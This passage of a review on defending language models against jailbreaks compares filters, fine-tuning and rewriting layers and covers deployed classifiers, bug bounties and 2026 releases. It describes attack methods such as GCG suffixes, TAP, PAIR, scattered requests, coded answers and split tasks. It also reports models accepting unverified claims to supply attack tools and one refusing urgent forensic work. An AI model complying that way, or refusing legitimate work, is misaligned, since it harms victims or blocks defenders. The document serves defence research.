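|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and PromptGuard | 19.2%, 54.0% | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| Three exchange classifiers | 67.0%, 70.8%, 67.2% | 96.8% | 86.7% |
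| A pair of input filters and a pair of exchange classifiers | 82.3%, 83.7% | 97.1% | 94.6% |

Together, the three exchange classifiers left about four times as many successful attacks as they would have if their misses were independent, presumably because they are all language models trained to recognise similar material. Adding a fourth raised the reduction in successful attacks only to 87.6%. The perplexity filter and PromptGuard together did better than independence would predict, so they must tend to catch different attacks. These predictions are rough because each figure is an average over five kinds of attack.

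All of this applies to fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that beat both defences, so having few such prompts helps only if they are hard to find.

### The Purple Problem

A defence can fail because the developer defined harm badly or because the defence did not enforce a good definition. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separates these causes by using an unambiguous rule, under which an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise.

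Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that tend to elicit the word "purple", such as one asking for popular purple fruits. Three chatbots, each with seven billion parameters, used the word in 85% to 89% of their answers to the test questions. The researchers then fine-tuned the chatbots with DPO, using pairs of answers with and without the word. After that, none of the chatbots used it in any answer to the test questions.

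The training failed against an attacker with access to the weights. Suffixes found by GCG made the fine-tuned models say "purple" at least 96.5% of the time. Fine-tuning did make the search harder. For one model, GCG needed 20 tokens and 100 steps before fine-tuning, and at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps afterwards.

Kim and colleagues next tried adversarial training, adding suffixes to half of the training questions. The retrained models resisted every new suffix that GCG had found using the earlier versions. But when GCG searched again using the retrained models, its suffixes worked 91% to 100% of the time. The retraining also weakened the models in a way unrelated to suffixes, raising the failure rate from less than 2% to between 27% and 75% when the questions were in French and the forbidden word was "violet".

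For the combined test, the researchers put three input layers, one at a time, in front of the models they had fine-tuned without suffixes. The first layer paraphrased the question, the second was a perplexity filter, and the third added four example exchanges in which the model declined to answer a question about purple. The table gives attack success rates across the three models.

| Input layer | Suffixes found without the layer | Attacks adapted to the layer |
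|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0% to 0.4% | 62.5% to 89.8% |
| Example refusals | 0%, 98.2% and 100% | 93.3% to 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 75.8% to 100% |

Paraphrasing and the perplexity filter would have looked almost perfect in a test with fixed attacks. The example refusals gave two of the models almost no protection, because nearly all the suffixes that got past the safety training also got past the examples.

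Nearly all the prompts adapted to the perplexity filter had a lower perplexity than any ordinary question, so no threshold could have separated the two groups. A windowed filter might still have detected the suffix.

Kim and colleagues conclude that existing defences cannot reliably enforce even a rule as simple as a ban on the word "purple", which makes it doubtful that they can enforce a complicated one. The rule was defined exactly and the training labels contained no errors, so a bad definition can't explain the failures. But the ban may be harder to enforce than it seems, because the questions contain the word and a model can't use what it already knows about harm to decide when to avoid it. The models were also small, and the attacker knew everything about them.

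A few lines of code that search each answer for "purple" would enforce the rule perfectly. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend more work on output checks, perhaps combined with fine-tuning so the check rejects fewer answers. For real harms, however, such a check works only as well as its definition of harm. When the researchers used the HarmBench classifier to filter a model's answers to a reading-comprehension test, it rejected 64.3% of them.

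### Jailbreaks against the whole pipeline

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested jailbreaks on models with a filter on both inputs and outputs. An attack succeeded only if its prompt passed the filter, the model gave a harmful answer, and that answer also passed the filter. The tests covered ten jailbreak methods, seven models and six filters, using 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic.

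The first main finding is that nearly every jailbreak method could be detected by at least one filter, so studies of models without filters had probably overstated the practical danger. For example, TAP, an automated search that keeps rewriting a prompt, succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B with no filter. OpenAI's moderation tool failed to detect 28% of TAP's attempts in either the input or the output, Llama Guard 8%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 only 1%. TAP's success rates against the full system could be lower, because the model may have refused some of the attempts that the filters missed.

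The second finding is that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and leaving harmless prompts alone. Xin and colleagues measured this on plain requests without jailbreaks:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 77% | 5% |
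| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |

PromptGuard flagged everything in this study, so its excellent detection of jailbreaks means little. The results for Llama Guard and o3 support the first finding better, but o3 took about seven seconds to check each exchange, compared with about 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard. The harmless requests were deliberately difficult (one asked for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology), so these filters would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary traffic.

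Xin and colleagues also found signs that the failures of models and filters coincide. The two Llama models were harder to jailbreak than the other open models, but attacks on them escaped detection more often. This may be partly because they refused more often, and a refusal contains nothing for a filter to flag. But refusals can't affect whether a filter flags the prompt, and the detection rates for prompts partly support the idea that the failures coincide. OpenAI's tool flagged 60% of TAP's prompts against Llama 2 and 71% of those against Mistral. For PAIR, a similar rewording attack, the rates were 59% and 73%. A model that refuses blunt requests may lead these attacks to try subtler prompts, which are also harder for a filter to catch. Some of the other attacks showed no difference or a difference in the opposite direction.

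A smaller test let the attacker adapt. With OpenAI's tool in place, standard TAP succeeded against Mistral 28.4% of the time. When TAP was changed to count an attempt as successful only if the answer also passed the filter, its success rate rose to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% when there was no filter. It needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters make jailbreaks require more effort. I agree, but 1.4 extra rounds would not deter many attackers. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, report a similar gap for layered filters, where an attack designed for the whole pipeline succeeded 71% of the time, while a standard attack never worked.

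Adapting an attack to one layer can also weaken it against the others. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that first compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks, then has a language model inspect it. In one test, an attacker program replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms so that they would no longer resemble the stored ones. Of these, 232 passed the first layer, 48 also passed the second, and 20 got a harmful answer from the main model, a success rate of 1.4%. The original jailbreaks had succeeded 4.9% of the time, so the rewording seems to have removed some of what made them work. An attacker could do better than 1.4%, though, since the originals did and this attacker had adapted only to the first layer.

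### When a layer helps or hinders refusals

The calculation at the start of this section treats the model's failure rate as fixed, but an input transformation can change it by making prompts differ from those in the model's safety training. Retokenisation weakened some models' refusals in this way.

Typing errors can have the same effect. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreaks that users had shared online, found that random errors in 10% of words raised the success rate of the most effective jailbreaks on a version of GPT-3.5 from 47.7% to 85.7%. SmoothLLM makes similar changes to a prompt as a defence. In the same study, ChatGPT refused less than 1% of requests to paraphrase jailbreaks. An operator therefore can't rely on a paraphrasing model's refusals as a second safeguard, although some models refuse more often.

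Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested input layers and safety fine-tuning both separately and together, which makes *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* one of the clearer comparisons. They used versions of LLaVA, which accepts images as well as text. One layer rewrote the request after analysing the user's intention, and another added a reminder to be responsible. The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter model on two sets of requests, MM-SafetyBench and MOSSBench.

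| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful resisted | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful resisted | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Fine-tuning | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Rewriting | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Rewriting and fine-tuning | 28% | 97% | 43% | 78% |
| Reminder | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Reminder and fine-tuning | 56% | 93% | 61% | 72% |

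On MM-SafetyBench, the reminder and the fine-tuning together did far better than their separate effects would suggest. The reminder may prompt the model to use what it learned in safety training. Rewriting and fine-tuning also worked better together than apart on that set. On MOSSBench, however, the combination resisted fewer harmful requests than fine-tuning alone and answered fewer harmless ones. Adding rewriting to fine-tuning made almost no difference on MOSSBench for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the decline may be specific to one model. Long and colleagues included few attacks designed to defeat these defences. Even the best combinations missed many harmful requests.

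*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a similar comparison that Google ran for prompt injection. The input layer was the warning placed after untrusted text, and the attack was a version of TAP that tried to extract a passport number through a calendar event.

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, with adversarial training | 94.6% | 6.2% |

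The warning accounted for most of the reduction in the attack's success. If the two defences had worked independently, about 10.2% of attacks would have succeeded against the pair, so they may have reinforced each other slightly. But Gemini 2.5 differs from its predecessor in more than its adversarial training, and Google does not state whether it optimised the attack again with both defences in place. The warning also told the model not to reveal private information, which suits this attack but would interfere when a user wants to share such information. Training mattered more against other attacks. In the same scenario, a search that produces random-looking strings succeeded 98.6% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and never against Gemini 2.5.

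### Training the layer and the model to fit

A developer can reduce bad interactions by training the model on the kind of prompt that the input layer produces. StruQ trains on prompts that contain its markers, and the noise-based method mentioned among the provable defences trains on prompts with gaps. Google instead used an input layer to create training data. It collected injections that fooled Gemini, ran them again with the warning in place, and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A classifier removed any that still followed the injected instruction. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on the remaining answers, so the model could learn to behave somewhat as if the warning were there. Google did not test this step separately, so its contribution to the results above is unknown.

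Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, trained the input layer to suit the model. Their layer is a small language model that rewrites every prompt. It first learns to turn a jailbreak back into the plain harmful request behind it. Reinforcement learning then rewards rewritten prompts that lead the main model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. If $y$ is the main model's answer, $y^{+}$ the answer it should give and $y^{-}$ the one it should not, the reward is

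$$S(y,y^{+})-\max\left(\frac{S(y,y^{-})-S(y^{+},y^{-})}{1-S(y^{+},y^{-})+\epsilon},\,0\right),$$

where *S* measures the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For a harmful request, $y^{+}$ is a refusal and $y^{-}$ a harmful answer. For a harmless one, $y^{+}$ is a good answer and $y^{-}$ a refusal. The second term penalises the rewriter only if the answer is closer to the wrong text than the right answer would be.

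The rewriter also keeps learning while in use. Whenever the main model refuses a prompt, the system treats that prompt as harmful and updates the rewriter so that the model is more likely to refuse similar ones. This is meant to stop attackers who make small changes to a prompt until it works. The researchers ran such attacks directly against the defended models. On Llama 3, one of these attacks, PAIR, succeeded 98% of the time with no defence, 90% with ordinary paraphrasing, 73% with SmoothLLM, 61% with the trained rewriter, and 31% when the rewriter kept learning. By the researchers' measure, the rewriter slightly improved the model's answers to harmless questions, whereas SmoothLLM made them worse.

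These are good results for a rewriting layer, although nearly a third of the attacks still worked. The test conditions also favoured continual learning, because about a third of the prompts were harmful, far more than most services receive, and the rewriter had many attacks to learn from. In ordinary use, a larger share of refusals would be mistakes, and the system would learn from those too. An attacker might also provoke refusals on purpose to make the service less useful, but Kaneko and colleagues did not test this.

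### The argument over layering

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google argues for and against external defences. It recommends layering defences because adversarial training protects mainly against known kinds of attack, and nobody can list every kind. A second defence can also force attackers to use more resources or methods that are easier to detect. But Google also calls external filters brittle and says they don't fix the root cause, which is that the model confuses trusted instructions with untrusted data.

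The adaptive tests support much of this objection. A filter cut TAP's success against Mistral by about 70% when the attack was not adapted to it, but by only about 10% when it was. Nasr and colleagues also got past several guardrails used together. Once an attacker learns to satisfy the filters, the model responds as it would have without them.

Training hasn't removed the root cause either. Kim and colleagues' models still output "purple" after adversarial training, and most of TAP's injections still worked on Gemini 2.5. An operator who rejected filters because they leave a weakness in the model would be relying on training that leaves one too. It makes more sense to ask whether a prompt that beats one defence is less likely to beat the other, which is more probable when the two rely on different kinds of evidence.

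Independent layers block more harmless prompts in total, though, because their false positives overlap less. Two filters that each block 5% of harmless prompts would together block 5% if they made the same mistakes, but 9.75% if their mistakes were independent. The operator wants filters that miss different attacks but block the same harmless prompts, and there is no obvious reason to expect a pair to do both.

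## Bug bounties and deployed systems

The safeguards that AI companies have described publicly mostly filter prompts or send them to a different model, and seldom rewrite them. The closest Anthropic's chat service comes to transforming prompts is its system prompt, which adds safety instructions but leaves the user's wording unchanged. Companies don't publish every safeguard they use, so some may rewrite prompts without saying so. But a preference for filters would make sense, since rewriting every prompt can make ordinary answers worse.

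Much of the detailed evidence about deployed filters comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in making its product look good. Its figures are still useful because they cover real traffic and a very large number of attempted attacks.

### Why Anthropic replaced its prompt filter

In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for the filters from a constitution, a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. One filter read the prompt, and the other read only the answer.

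*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways testers got past this pair of filters. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the prompt filter didn't recognise it. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which the output filter didn't recognise as harmful because it couldn't see the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. This difference worried the researchers because it suggested attackers could find a method that reduced the quality of the answers less.

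Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone, then rechecks the whole exchange with each new batch of tokens the model writes. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put them together, and a coded answer is easier to interpret next to the prompt that set up the code. The classifier needed no special training, because Anthropic's existing prompt filter worked well when it was given the answer too.

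Anthropic compared the two designs by paying outsiders to attack them. The testers looked for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure when an attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as a model without safeguards would. Testers found 13 serious failures of the old pair in 695,000 queries (one in about 53,000) and two of the exchange classifier in 226,000 (one in 113,000).

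With so few failures, the difference could be luck. If the two designs were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The designs also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the filter. The time attackers needed also favours the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the old pair got answers to all eight questions at the required standard, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. The only attack that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

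### Making the filter affordable

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair, because it used a larger model to read the answers. Cunningham and colleagues first reduced this with a cascade. A small filter checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger model, which blocks it or lets it through. A false alarm from the small filter only uses some extra computing power, so the filter can be oversensitive. It passed on about 10% of traffic.

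They then replaced the small filter with a linear probe, which reads the activations that the main model has already calculated. At each token *t*, the probe computes a score and a probability of harm,

$$z_t=W^\top\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t),$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all the model's layers, and training sets *W* and *b*. This takes very little work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a separate filter with four billion parameters.

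Training the probe was harder than running it. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an exchange before it is finished. Suppose two conversations begin identically and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then minimising

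$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_{s}}},$$

where *y* is the label and $\ell$ the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The weights $w_t$ concentrate on the places where the probe is most confident of harm. If the averaged scores at three points were −4, −4 and 2, the third would get 99.5% of the weight, so the harmless opening would hardly count. The same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, and averaging stops one odd token from causing a block.

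In the final system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then decides using a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the filter. The combination stopped more attacks than either alone. It may work so well because the probe's scores agreed less with the filter's scores than those of another language-model filter did.

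The table compares the four designs. Computing costs are relative to the old pair.

| Design | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per million | Computing cost | Refusals per million real queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 380 |
| Small filter, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 360 |
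| Probe, then combined score | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 500 |

The evidence for the saving in compute is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in robustness. The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its original filters added 23% to the compute needed to run a model. If that figure also holds for the old pair in the table, the final system would add less than 1%. Testers found one failure in 198,000 queries, which is encouraging, but at the old pair's rate they would have expected only about four failures, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time.

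Refusals have also fallen. The original filters refused 3,800 of every million real queries. Anthropic tested the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, recording its verdicts without acting on them, and it flagged 500 per million. Most of this fall doesn't seem to come from the new design, though, since the original filters refused only 730 per million when Cunningham and colleagues measured them again. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. All these rates include justified refusals, so the false positive rates must be lower. The rates are also low partly because the filters cover a narrow subject that few users ask about.

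But a probe needs the main model's activations, so a company that rents a model can't add one, and the developer has to train a new probe for each model.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a technique that got it to answer all eight questions to the required standard. Nobody had found such a technique in the bounty for the two-filter cascade either, but experts working outside that bounty found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had defeated both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute recommended that companies also look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

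### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The release came close to a natural experiment on filters, because both versions have the same weights and therefore the same safety training, so any difference in their test results comes from the filters.

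When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the system tells the user. The same happens with apparent attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic notes in its launch announcement that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal, so a false positive does less harm to the user. However, someone with a harmful request still reaches a capable model. The safety of rerouting therefore depends on the weaker model, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, lacks the reasoning ability to carry out the high-risk requests.

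For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic set the filters to block requests outright. Fable 5 then made no progress on any of the offensive tasks. But nobody tried to evade the filters, so the test shows that they recognise plain requests and leaves open how well they resist attack. Other tests addressed this:

- An outside partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them.
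- An automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could start again whenever the filters blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were much simpler than real hacking.
- A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one during a brief initial test.

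The comparison is harder to make outside the laboratory. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos 5, so a lower rate of misuse among its users might result from that choice and be weak evidence of what the filters prevent on Fable 5.

Fable 5's filters sent requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that the earlier system flagged, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects. If a session had 20 queries, each equally likely to be rerouted, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries. At launch, Anthropic rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, so biologists would have met the filters far more often than novelists. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the safeguards overeager and not especially precise.

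*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Fable 5 gives degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. A degraded answer can be harder for a user to detect than a refusal or an announced change of model.

### The suspension and the repair

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals immediately and couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

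Anthropic tested less capable models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

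Critics objected to calling this a jailbreak. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Kate Moussouris, who wrote that the Amazon researchers had mainly asked the model to repair faulty code, then manually turned its output into tests of the repairs. Defenders do the same every day. Moussouris argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs. The new classifier's extra false positives fit this argument, since they affect the same kind of work.

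Anthropic more or less accepts the underlying point. A post by Anthropic after the relaunch sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its security | Block it until Anthropic can better control who has access |
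| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share for safety |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow it, with occasional mistakes |

The post states that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A prompt doesn't reliably contain that information. A security tester and a burglar can send identical requests, so even a perfect filter couldn't tell them apart from the text alone. This problem is separate from the mathematical limits on filtering and more common in practice. Anthropic deals with it partly by blocking requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and partly by checking who its customers are.

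The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a reason to take the government's side more seriously. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release publicly, and if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5's filters, the public would in effect have Mythos 5. But that argument depends on how much a jailbreak unlocks, and the reported technique seems to have unlocked only a small and fairly harmless part of what the filters blocked.

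Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores a technique on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools is at level 0 whatever its other scores. The Amazon technique would presumably be at or near level 0 if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same. The scale addresses a weakness of attack success rates, which count a trivial success and a catastrophic one equally. But someone has to judge what attackers could already do, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that judgement.

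### How quickly a filter can change

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, argued that developers should put less effort into making a defence that never fails and more into repairing it quickly. They tested this idea with six kinds of jailbreak:

1. The defender sees a few successful examples of each kind.
2. A language model writes about 1,000 variations on the examples of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests.
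3. The defender uses the variations, along with ordinary prompts, to update the defence.
4. The researchers test it on new attacks of the same kinds, and on altered versions that the defender has not seen.

The best of five methods fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 as an input filter. Given one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%, averaged over three models. It refused only slightly more harmless prompts. Another method used a language model to write search patterns for known attacks. It also worked well on attacks of the same kind, but much less well on altered ones. A third method transformed the input by adding a defensive instruction to the end of each prompt. It sometimes did better against altered attacks than against the original kinds, but it stopped fewer attacks than the fine-tuned filter.

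Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 was similarly effective against the reported technique, but its speed is hard to compare with Peng and colleagues' result because they counted the examples a defender needs, not the hours the work takes. Fable 5 was under export controls for 18 days, during which Anthropic also reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and tested other models. Anthropic does not say how long the new classifier took to train, though Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that training may have been the easy part of the repair.

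The attacks differed more clearly in how much blocking them would affect ordinary users. Peng and colleagues' jailbreaks included enciphered text and long lists of fake conversations, which look nothing like most users' messages. A filter can learn to block these without affecting many other people. The Amazon technique looked like ordinary programming, so a filter that blocked it was bound to block some ordinary programmers' requests too.

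Anthropic has since reduced some of these problems. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update on August 7 cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and its filters still triggered more often than those of Claude Opus 5. None of these changes to the filters required Anthropic to retrain the main model.

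Rapid repair requires somebody to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the defender could identify harmful answers after users had received them. Amazon's researchers reported what they had found, which a criminal wouldn't do. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' data, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. The filters therefore reduce privacy as well as causing refusals, and laboratory comparisons of defences don't measure the loss of privacy.

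### What real attackers type

Security researchers rarely see the prompts that criminals use. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on logs that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor left on attackers' machines. Most attackers claimed to have permission, for instance by saying that they owned the equipment, and the models complied. Others split a risky job into parts and spread them over several sessions. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate evasion.

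In one case, someone with little programming knowledge asked a model for tools to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's defences. The model supplied the basic tools, then began to object as the purpose became clearer. By then, the person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. In another case, a model described a bulk email plan as close to phishing, but reversed its assessment after the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former members of his own website. The names of the mailing lists suggested otherwise, but the model supplied an innocent explanation for them.

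These cases seem to involve users persuading models to comply, so they are better evidence about trained refusals than about separate filters. A filter like Fable 5's, which blocks high-risk hacking requests whatever the stated reason, would be harder to get past this way, but it would also block the many professionals whose claims are true. The operator has to accept all such claims, disregard them all or check users' identities.

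The logs also don't give a success rate for attacks in general, because attackers who leave logs behind may be less careful than most, and people who gave up after a refusal are less likely to appear in a collection of malicious projects. The study does show that some real attackers succeed without the adaptive searches that researchers use to break defences. It also found that skill still mattered, since novices built working tools but had trouble improving them, while experts used the same assistants to produce sophisticated attacks.

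After a model refused one attacker's request, the attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task. A filter protects only the service it belongs to, and refusals on that service also affect defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how the AI company Hugging Face asked a cloud-based model to analyse forensic data during a breach in July 2026. The model refused, which delayed the company's response. False positives can matter much more in an emergency than on an ordinary day.

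### Other developers and the decision to release

OpenAI also uses filters in stages. Its biology system starts with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second check that uses more compute follows. Anthropic's first stage is a probe that looks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content. Detecting a topic is easier, but a topic filter must also send harmless biology conversations, such as homework questions, to the second stage. Axios reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to models with strong hacking skills.

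Protection varies widely between companies and models. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a Cisco test of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.9% to 88.3% of the time. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and found that the two kinds of test ranked the models differently. A buyer who compared only single-message results could therefore choose the wrong model. Tests like this measure the system as the company provides it, so they can't easily separate the effect of training from that of filters.

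Some companies now treat the quality of their safeguards as a condition for releasing a model. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced new safety practices after finding that its forthcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic held at the time that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

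Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) again describes a single model offered in two versions. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. These programmes provide some of the information about users that a filter can't get from a prompt.

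Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He also argued in the essay that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. The pause suggests that Anthropic did not consider safety training sufficient for a general release, and it shows that filters can delay a release even though they are quicker to change than models.
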